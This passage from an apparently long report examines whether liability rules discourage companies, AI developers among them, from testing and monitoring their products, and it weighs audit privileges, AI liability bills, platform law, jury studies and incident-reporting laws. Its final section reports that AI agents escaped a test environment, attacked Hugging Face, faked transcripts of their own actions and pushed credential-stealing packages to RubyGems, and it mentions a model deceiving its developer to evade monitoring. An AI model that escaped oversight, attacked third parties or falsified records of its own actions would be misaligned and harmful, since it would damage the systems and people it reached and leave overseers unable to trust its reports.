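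In one of the main models, privilege laws reduced emissions by 15.7% of the sample average, while complete immunity increased them by 11.7%. In a second model, which accounted for past emissions, privilege reduced emissions by 8.1% in the long run and immunity increased them by 4.5%. Limited reductions in fines, similar to the EPA's, also tended to lower emissions, but some of these estimates were not statistically significant. The effect was clearest where the discounts applied only to small businesses, with estimated emissions cuts of 8.7% and 11%.

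Guerrero and Innes interpret this as a trade-off between auditing and prevention. All three rewards encourage firms to audit, but complete immunity removes so much of the penalty that firms take less care. Immunity caused the same problem in the AI agent example. Nearly all the states with immunity also had a privilege law, and adding the two estimates suggests that the combination lowered emissions by about 4%. On these figures, a state with both laws would have cut emissions more by keeping the privilege and dropping the immunity.

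The results need some caution because states chose their own laws, perhaps in response to trends in local industry that the study couldn't fully control for. The facilities also reported their own emissions. A firm that audits more carefully may discover emissions it hadn't been counting, so its reported pollution can rise even if its actual pollution doesn't.

The finding on privilege doesn't necessarily contradict Arlen and Kraakman's criticism, because the comparisons are different. Guerrero and Innes compare states that had a privilege with states that didn't. Arlen and Kraakman compare a privilege with a well-designed composite regime, which no state in the study had. A privilege could be better than nothing and still be worse than a penalty that depends on whether the firm looked. It would also do more harm in AI cases that depend on private lawsuits, because injured people would lose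 access to the evidence, whereas environmental inspectors can take their own samples.

### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have shielded AI developers from liability for "critical harms" if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

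The bill did require some searching. The protocol had to summarise the developer's testing procedures, and the developer had to follow it before releasing the model. The report had to summarise the test results and what the developer did about the risks it found. But the developer wrote the protocol itself, and the bill set no minimum standard for the tests. It also let the developer redact both documents to protect trade secrets, proprietary information or the model's security.

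The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor its model after release, but immunity depended only on following the protocol before release. A developer could promise to monitor its model, stop the day after launch and apparently still keep its immunity.

Two other provisions made ignorance more attractive. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer that had barely tested the new model could more easily claim that it foresaw none, although a court could reject this as unreasonable. The protection also didn't cover recklessness, so a developer that found a serious danger and released the model anyway might lose it, while one whose weak tests missed the danger would probably keep it.

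A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The federal evaluation would at least have brought in an outside examiner. The EU option rewarded developers for agreeing to the requirements, and the bill didn't say that they would lose their protection if they then broke them.

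PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill and that critics considered it unusually permissive. The bill stalled in the Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill's official record, lists several extensions of a committee deadline before the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026.

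Illinois instead passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It requires large AI companies to develop plans for reducing risk and to have yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026), so developers must look for failures rather than being rewarded for publishing. Amendments to the bill clarified that it creates no civil liability (CNHI, *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). An injured person therefore can't sue just because a developer skipped its audit, but might still use the missing audit as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

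### The RISE Act and find-and-cure defences

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when their AI product makes an error while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, which describe what the model can do and how the developer intends it to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known limitations and failures. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

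This mainly rewards publishing. Because of the word "known", a developer with few test results has less to disclose. The bill would also require the developer to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new type of failure, or risk losing its immunity. That is sensible if the developer keeps looking, but a developer can avoid having anything to report by no longer testing. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring developers to disclose failures that reasonable testing would have revealed.

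Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It gave a defence to a company that discovered and cured a violation through red-teaming, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged from users. The company also had to follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, and it had to prove all this itself. Colorado postponed the act's start to June 2026, and legislators have debated replacing it, but the defence remains a useful model because it rewards companies for looking for problems and fixing them.

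The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits a short list of deliberate abuses, such as developing an AI system to encourage suicide. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing, feedback or, if it follows a recognised risk framework, an internal review. Unlike Colorado's defence, this one doesn't expressly require the defendant to fix the violation. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to fix a violation after the state's attorney general notifies them. This may discourage companies from looking for violations, since they can wait until the attorney general finds one, then fix it and escape a penalty.

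| Measure | Does it require a search? | Does it require disclosure? | Does it require a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA audit policy | Yes, for the full discount | Yes, to the EPA | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Yes, but to the developer's own standard | Yes, in published summaries | Only if the developer's protocol does |
| RISE Act, as introduced | Very little | Yes, in published documents | No |
| Colorado defence, 2024 text | Yes, or feedback the company encouraged | No | Yes |
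| Texas defence | Yes, or feedback from others | No | Not expressly |

Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado and Texas laws, so their defences don't protect a developer from an ordinary negligence claim. If they were extended to such claims as a complete defence, people robbed by an AI agent before its developer found and fixed the flaw would get no compensation from the developer. The EPA's division of fines suggests a better rule. A developer that found the flaw through its own search, disclosed it and promptly fixed it could be exempt from punitive damages but would still have to compensate the people it had harmed.

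## Learning from industries where knowledge brought liability

Online platforms, manufacturers and social media companies have long worked under rules that expose a company to more liability for knowing about a danger than for failing to look for it. If such rules discourage companies from looking for dangers, the effect should be visible in these industries.

### Online platforms

CompuServe, an early online service, hosted a forum that carried a daily newsletter about journalists. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a competitor of the newsletter sued CompuServe over allegedly defamatory statements in it. An outside firm ran the forum, and CompuServe had not reviewed the newsletter before it appeared. A federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book contains.

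Prodigy, a rival service whose users sent about 60,000 messages a day, did more to control its bulletin boards. It published content rules, used software to screen messages for offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage sued over anonymous posts that accused it of fraud. A New York state judge held that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher, like a newspaper, so it could be liable for posts that none of its staff had seen.

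Prodigy would have been safer from liability if it had moderated nothing. Congress responded within nine months with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996). The law does not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it also protects the service when it removes objectionable material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied the protection even to services that had received a complaint. It reasoned that if knowing about a post made a service liable, the service would have a reason not to investigate.

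Section 230 removed the penalty for looking and most of the penalty for not looking. Someone defamed online usually has no claim against the platform, even if it moderates carelessly. A similar immunity for AI developers would give them no reason to look for failures, which is the weakness Arlen and Kraakman saw in audit privileges. The Prodigy rule didn't last long enough for anyone to tell whether it led services to moderate less.

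Section 230 does not cover copyright or federal crimes, and in both areas Congress made a platform's duties depend on what it knows. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998), a company that hosts users' files can lose its safe harbour if it knows about infringing material, or about facts that make the infringement obvious, and doesn't promptly remove it. Another federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they actually know about it. Neither law requires a company to search for such material. In 2024 Congress raised the maximum fine for a large service's first failure to report child sexual abuse material from $150,000 to $850,000.

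Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches for child abuse material. If the government forced companies to search users' files, courts might treat the companies as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. This concern could apply to a law that made AI developers read users' chats for signs of crime, but it would hardly apply to one that made them test their own models.

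In *Viacom v. YouTube*, a media company sued over about 63,000 clips. YouTube's own staff had estimated that 75% to 80% of the videos people watched contained copyrighted material. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that this general knowledge did not end YouTube's protection from copyright liability, and that YouTube would have to know about specific infringing clips. Willful blindness could count as knowledge, but a general failure to monitor did not, because the law did not require monitoring.

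Viacom then argued that YouTube had the burden of proving it had not known about the clips. The trial judge disagreed in 2013, holding that copyright owners had to identify infringements. Since nobody could show which clips YouTube's staff had known about, Viacom lost. The two companies settled the following year.

Viacom's evidence included an example of a company choosing to know less about infringement on its site. In September 2005, YouTube co-founder Chad Hurley asked colleagues to remove a button that let users flag copyrighted videos. He worried that a flag could count as notice and make YouTube liable, and he preferred to wait for copyright owners to complain.

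Yet YouTube built one of the largest search systems of this kind. In October 2007, seven months after Viacom sued, it introduced what became Content ID, which compares uploads with files copyright owners supply. Owners can block a matching video or take its advertising revenue, so the system also helped YouTube do business with them.

Platforms vary much more in how hard they look for child abuse material. In 2023 Meta sent more than 30 million reports to the American clearing house for such material, Google about 1.5 million and Apple 267. All three had the same legal duty. Apple had planned to scan photos on users' phones before uploading them to its cloud storage, but dropped the plan in 2022 after critics objected that it threatened privacy. Report counts also depend on what people use each service for, but a gap this large suggests that a company's product and its policy on privacy can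 matter more than the knowledge rule.

Platforms can usually respond easily to what they find, by deleting a file and sending a report. An AI developer that scans chats for fraud can similarly close an account. But if it finds that its model tends to commit fraud unprompted, it may have to retrain the model or delay its release. The platforms' willingness to search is therefore weak evidence that a developer would look for that kind of flaw.

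### Juries and companies that weighed a risk

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu severely burned its passengers. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, attributes the size of the award partly to the company's own study of fire risks and the cost of design changes. The trial judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. In another case, six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had calculated that a new latch would cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per van. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, but an appeals court overturned that award.

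To find out whether jurors punish companies for analysing risk, Viscusi surveyed almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each read an account of a car accident, and the accounts differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Respondents were more likely to award punitive damages if the company had weighed the cost of safety against the risk. According to *Corporate Risk Analysis*, even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely.

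Respondents in Viscusi's study imposed larger penalties on companies that placed a higher value on human life. This is perverse, because a company that values a life at $3 million will fix more hazards than one that values it at $1 million. Viscusi thinks the respondents anchored on the company's figure, so a larger figure led to a larger award.

*Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) reports two further experiments. In the first, mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, although the amount depended on how the trial presented the analysis. In the second, jurors could not or would not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that state judges did better on similar problems. They had more accurate beliefs about risk and were less inclined to think that companies should eliminate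 it. A legislature worried about this bias could let judges instead of juries set punitive damages for AI developers, where its constitution allows this.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun finds the main result unsurprising, given the public anger at Ford for deciding against an $11 safety change to its Pinto. Chrysler's figures make it plausible that people object more to such decisions than to the cost-benefit analysis behind them. Fitting the new latch to a million vans would have cost 60 cents per van. At $3 million per life, roughly the value American transport regulators used in the 1990s, the latch was worth fitting if it saved one life for every five million vans. Chrysler argued that the defect posed no significant risk, but a jury that disagreed could have punished it for a bad decision without objecting to cost-benefit analysis.

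The survey also can't show whether carmakers responded by analysing fewer risks. They have to certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, so they would do a lot of testing whatever juries thought. Liability may have more effect on what they write down. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, cites a 2023 guide for company lawyers on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell".

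A lawyer could use OpenAI's written reasons for accepting a model's remaining risk against the company, much as the boy's family used Chrysler's calculation. A plain test result is less damaging in court because it need not include a comparison of lives with money. A developer could therefore keep testing but stop recording why it released the model.

### Untested chemicals

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) gives the clearest argument that liability rewards ignorance. Someone suing a manufacturer over a cancer that appears decades after exposure needs scientific evidence that the chemical can cause the disease. If nobody has tested the chemical, the case normally fails. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research, but the results might be used against it in court.

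Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Researchers would need about six million animals to be 95% confident that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals. A basic laboratory screening test, by contrast, cost less than $10,000. Courts made injured people bear the burden of both kinds of uncertainty.

Thorough testing did not reliably protect manufacturers from liability. Many states gave manufacturers a defence if their research met the state of the art, but a manufacturer couldn't be sure that its case would be heard in one of those states or that a court would consider its tests good enough. If the tests fell slightly short, the manufacturer lost the defence and had produced evidence that the other side could use.

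The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found large gaps in testing in a 1984 study that Wagner cites.

| Kind of substance | Number in use | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their other ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
| Pesticides and their other ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
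| Other chemicals in commerce | 48,523 | About 80% |

These figures fit Wagner's argument, but they fit other explanations at least as well. All these manufacturers faced similar rules on causation, yet makers of drugs and pesticides, which need official approval before sale, tested much more. Testing a chemical for cancer and birth defects cost $300,000 to $700,000 in 1982, and competitors could use the results for free. Customers rarely noticed whether a manufacturer had tested its product. If a manufacturer reported a bad result, regulators might demand more tests or restrict sales. Wagner discusses all these factors and notes that nobody seemed to have measured the effect of liability on testing for delayed harms.

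Later events also suggest that publicity and pressure from regulators can get companies to test without any change in liability. In 1998 the EPA challenged the chemical industry to provide basic safety data on widely used chemicals, and companies volunteered to do so for more than 2,000 of them.

Companies may also overlook dangers because of how they are organised. Wagner cites a study of nine manufacturers where responsibility for design was so divided that managers could wrongly assume someone else had tested for safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures allowed people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". Japanese law already made nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, so a company can avoid unwelcome facts even when ignorance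 is no defence.

Ignorance didn't always protect chemical and drug companies. Merrell Dow, which made the morning sickness drug Bendectin, faced many lawsuits over birth defects despite weak evidence that the drug caused them. In one Texas case, a jury awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages. Wagner cites interviews in which jurors said they spent more time on the company's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. The Texas Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1997 because the evidence of causation was too weak. A company that failed to test might therefore anger a jury and still win on appeal.

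Wagner proposed making a manufacturer's protection from liability depend on how much it had tested its product. If it had not done minimal testing, an injured person would only have to show that they had been exposed to the product and had suffered a serious harm that it might have caused. The manufacturer would then have to disprove causation. If it had done minimal testing, the injured person would have to prove causation. A manufacturer that had published a comprehensive set of tests finding little risk would be immune, even if later research showed that the product was harmful.

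In the same year, the law professor Margaret Berger made a similar proposal in *Eliminating General Causation*. According to Pierce in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, Berger would have held a company liable if it negligently failed to test or warn and the injury was of a type that exposure might cause. The company could avoid liability only by proving that its product could not have caused the injury or that something else caused it. Berger would also have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable without limit.

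Pierce agrees that existing law deters testing, but thinks both proposals would do more harm than good. He imagines a cancer patient who has drunk a cup of coffee and a glass of orange juice every morning for ten years. Both contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals. The patient could sue the producers of both and probably thousands of other companies, none of which could prove that its product was harmless. With more than a million new cases of cancer a year in the United States, these suits would overwhelm the courts.

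Pierce also doubts that courts could decide how much testing is enough. If they required the roughly $231 million it cost to develop a new drug, testing about 39,000 untested chemicals would cost almost $9 trillion, close to a year's output of the American economy at the time. He admits that the $231 million includes more than testing. Wagner's minimal test, at $10,000 per chemical, would cost about $390 million in total. The cost of the proposal therefore depends heavily on how much testing courts require.

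For this reason, Wagner wanted agencies to publish lists of required tests. Pierce thinks this is a promising start but also thinks cheap tests would create a new problem. About half of the substances tested had caused cancer in animals. A company whose cheap test gave a worrying result would have satisfied Wagner's minimum, but a jury might be furious that it had not investigated further. Courts might then shift the burden to that company too, and manufacturers would again have a reason to fear bad results.

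Courts did not adopt the proposals. They reached a broad consensus on what injured people must prove, which *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* describes and defends. Berger and Aaron Twerski later suggested letting patients who couldn't prove causation sue over the loss of an informed choice. *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'* (Bernstein, 2005) objects that this could make a drug's manufacturer liable even in a case like Bendectin. Brown (2026) notes that the causation requirement is still hardest to apply to newly emerging environmental illnesses. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, continues to argue that companies avoid liability by controlling research. No one yet knows whether shifting the burden would have led manufacturers to test more.

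Pierce's objection about thousands of defendants is weaker for many AI cases. If an agent deletes a company's files, logs may identify the agent, and there are few suspects. But if someone claims that months of conversations with a chatbot worsened their depression, the case looks much more like Tom Smith's, because depression has many possible causes. A rule for AI could require evidence that the model probably contributed to the harm before shifting the burden to a developer that failed to test.

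### Social media research on teenagers

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied from Facebook (now Meta). According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company's own research had produced a damaging finding, and lawsuits followed.

In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had tried to limit the company's liability by advising researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" or "limit" parts of their work, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports. The ruling concerned four documents from November 2022 to July 2023. Meta replied that these were routine discussions with lawyers and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's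 *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

This is strong evidence that liability influenced how Meta recorded its research, but the ruling has limits. Williams was deciding whether Meta could keep the documents confidential. Attorney-client privilege does not protect advice sought to commit a crime or fraud, and the District had to show only probable cause that Meta had sought such advice, which is much less than it would need to win the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to intervene in July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error. Meta had to meet a difficult test, so the refusal does not mean that the appeals court agreed with Williams.

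Federal judges have been more cautious. In June 2026 a magistrate judge rejected an attempt by state attorneys general to use the same exception for communications about a different document, but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of that document (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). In September another order required Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents. The injured people's lawyers alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with the abbreviation for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

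In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on the dangers its virtual reality products posed to children. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. That count can't show whether research declined after the leak, because it includes no studies from before it. In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because outsiders had misinterpreted the leaked findings (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). Doing so would limit what outsiders see without necessarily reducing the amount of research.

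Other claims come from plaintiffs and from documents whose meaning is in dispute. In filings made public in November 2025, plaintiffs alleged that Meta had ended a project after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said it ended the project because the study's method was flawed. The project ended before Haugen's leak, so if the allegation is true, the leak can't have been the only reason Meta avoided such research. In October 2026, Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported that newly unredacted documents showed Meta rejecting internal proposals to study social media's effects on teenagers' health.

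The states' main case against Meta ended without a verdict. In August 2026, during the trial, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the potential total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

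The states also accused Meta of lying. The California Attorney General alleged that Meta knew its product was dangerous and misled children and their families about it. If that was the main source of its liability, Meta could have reduced the risk by publishing its findings, changing its products, or doing less research. Another company might overlook the first two options and conclude from the case that it should never study teenagers.

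Liability is also hard to separate from Meta's other reasons for caution. The leak badly damaged its reputation, and an embarrassing study could do so again even if nobody sued. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in two rounds beginning in November 2022, so it may have had less money for this kind of research. Since 2023, European law has given Meta a reason to do more of it by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to children. The public evidence makes it fairly clear that Meta's lawyers tried to change how researchers described their work, but much less clear that Meta did less research because it feared lawsuits.

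Like Meta, AI developers employ the researchers and hold the data that outsiders would need. The two cases are almost the same for research on how a chatbot affects teenagers' mental health. They are less alike for tests of whether an agent follows instructions or breaks into other computers, because a developer needs many of those results to build a product that works. Fear of lawsuits is therefore more likely to reduce research into slow psychological harms, which a developer can ignore for years without its product seeming worse to customers.

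## Judging how AI developers respond today

No published study appears to have measured whether liability rules make AI developers test and monitor their models more or less. The available evidence is indirect and consists of a 2023 prediction by legal scholars, recent lawsuits and incident reports, and developers' disclosures about their own decisions.

### The prediction that developers would not inquire

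*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) applies American law to the harmful text that red-teamers regularly get chatbots to produce, such as false accusations and encouragement to commit suicide. Many claims over harmful speech depend on the defendant's state of mind. If a chatbot falsely accuses a politician of robbery, for example, the politician must show that the defendant knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The paper warns that where the law requires recklessness or worse, developers might avoid liability "by not inquiring into what their model says or why".

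They also saw a legal risk for developers that fix the failures they find. Suppose a developer learns that its chatbot invents crimes and retrains it with corrected answers. The chatbot becomes safer, but the corrections help prove that the developer knew about the problem. Section 230, the immunity for online platforms, may make this worse. A chatbot that only quotes other people's websites might qualify for it, but one trained to write safer answers of its own might not.

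Henderson and colleagues identified two things that weaken these incentives. Under negligence, retraining the chatbot is evidence of reasonable care. Courts could also decide that general knowledge of the problem satisfies the state-of-mind requirement for defamation, and every developer now knows that chatbots make some things up. But courts in copyright cases have usually required knowledge of specific infringements, as in the YouTube litigation, and they might do the same here. Henderson and colleagues would prefer to drop the requirement for defamation by AI and ask whether the developer used standard practices to reduce the risk.

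Not testing at all has since become harder to defend. *Operational Agency* argues that red-teaming is now an industry standard, so skipping it can itself be evidence of negligence.

The leading developers test their models and monitor how people use them, so the simplest form of the prediction, that developers would avoid looking for failures, has not come true. However, Henderson and colleagues were mainly concerned with claims that require proof of knowledge or recklessness, and most injured people can also sue for negligence. A better test is whether developers look less where knowledge could create a new legal duty, such as when a user seems to be planning violence.

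### A duty to warn about dangerous users

In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior asks whether a company that notices such a user should have to warn someone. American law already imposes a similar duty on psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

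Her family sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who has good reason to believe that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most states now recognise some version of this duty. The original decision also covered therapists who should have recognised the danger by the standards of their profession, so a therapist could not avoid the duty through inattention. California's legislature later limited the duty to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

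Lior is drawn to the case for extending the duty to AI companies. Many of them already have systems that detect worrying conversations, and they have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists. But Lior worries that a duty to monitor users and act on what they say could lead companies to monitor less, since they might reason that they can't be liable for what they don't know.

The number of users makes this worry more serious. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag 450 dangerous users and about 500,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, human review would take nearly 42,000 hours. A company held responsible for every mistake might well prefer a less sensitive detector.

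Lior proposes a narrow duty that applies only after an AI system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the flag. The duty could begin with the most serious and credible threats. This would spare companies from liability for missing one dangerous user among hundreds of millions. But companies would still have an incentive to look less, because they could avoid the duty by having people review fewer flags. A legislature that adopted this rule would also need to require companies to have a reasonable system for detecting threats and sending them to reviewers.

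Therapists' duty to warn gives another reason for caution. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by 5%, possibly because some patients avoided treatment for fear that their therapist would report them. Chatbot users could similarly move to a service that monitors less. But this is a single estimate from a different profession, and people don't usually open a chatbot to get treatment for violent thoughts.

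### Developers' own flags as evidence

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before committing suicide. OpenAI has admitted that it banned the shooter's ChatGPT account before the attack, but the shooter opened a second one (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In September the province joined the victims and families who were suing OpenAI in California. The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police about conversations that staff had flagged as dangerous (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

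In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026) counted 38 lawsuits in that court over the attack and set out the province's eight claims. The table shows how OpenAI's monitoring is relevant to five of those claims. No court has ruled on whether any of the allegations are true.

| Claim | Role of OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | Reviewers allegedly identified a credible risk |
| Aiding and abetting | The claim requires actual knowledge, and the flags are evidence of it |
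| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI allegedly supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had removed for violent misuse |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI allegedly promised to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly |
| Defective design | Little, because the claim concerns how ChatGPT responds to users |

The first four claims would be much harder to bring against a company that had never scanned the shooter's conversations. In the lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is less convincing in a case where the company had already banned the shooter's account for violent content.

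The negligent undertaking claim creates a particularly awkward incentive because, if it succeeds, a company that volunteers to look for threats could owe more than one that never offered. The province would still have to prove the other elements of the claim, and Sharma notes it's unclear whether the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's promise.

Other families have cited companies' own flags in lawsuits against them. Lior describes a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had allegedly formed a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini. His father alleges that Google flagged his son's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks but did not restrict the account. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

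But records can also help the developer. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes OpenAI's request to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty to warn and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. The company says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

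The plaintiffs also claim that an update in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that, after a series of safety responses, the shooter complained about the new model and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. OpenAI could not have made either argument without the logs. A court might still find the refusals irrelevant if it decides OpenAI should have called the police.

A developer that keeps such records also risks having to publish them. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, although tactical advice and some identifying details will stay secret. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Corley found the company had not shown that the need for secrecy outweighed the public interest. Such publicity can hurt a developer even if it wins in court.

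These cases show that looking for failures can increase a developer's exposure to lawsuits, but they don't show that developers look less as a result. OpenAI instead publicly promised to improve its safety measures, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not telling the police about the banned account, IT之家 reports. But an outsider would have trouble noticing if a company quietly sent fewer flags to human reviewers. The lawsuits are also a biased sample, because a company that never scanned its users' conversations would have no flags for anyone to cite.

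### What developers must report

Incident-reporting laws require developers to tell a regulator when something goes wrong. Like liability, they can discourage developers from looking for failures, since a developer has to report only what it finds. They can also leave out serious events by defining "incident" too narrowly.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and to track, document and report "serious incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the definition was written for finished AI systems, before legislators added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of certain fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

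This definition fits computer break-ins badly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in an escape from a test environment, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Some faked the transcripts of their own actions. But nobody was hurt, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and "property" in the AI Act seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack.

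OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI has signed both treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although neither is legally binding. LawAI argues that both are best read to cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident. In June, an Australian government health portal was breached in another incident involving OpenAI, and the company has not said whether it told the AI Office. LawAI suggests that the unclear definition may partly explain this. OpenAI might also have thought the RubyGems incident too minor to report, but the public record doesn't show how it decided.

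The act's scope is a second problem. The act clearly applies to models on the European market, but it is less clear whether it applies to models that a developer uses only internally. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The act probably covered that attack because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part, but it might not cover a future attack that involved only internal models.

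California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is narrower in some ways. LawAI points out that a developer must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

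Developers could exploit that last condition by investigating a deceptive model very little, which would make it easier to say they aren't sure the risk has increased. A thorough investigation may lead them to conclude that it has and that they must file a report.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would remove the physical harm requirement for stolen model weights and loss of control. The table compares how the rules would treat three events in which nobody is hurt.

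| Event | EU AI Act, read literally | EU guidelines and code | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's servers | Probably not reportable | Arguably reportable | Usually not reportable | Reportable if it counts as loss of control |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Probably not reportable | Reportable if serious | Not reportable | Reportable |
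| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Not reportable | Unclear | Only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

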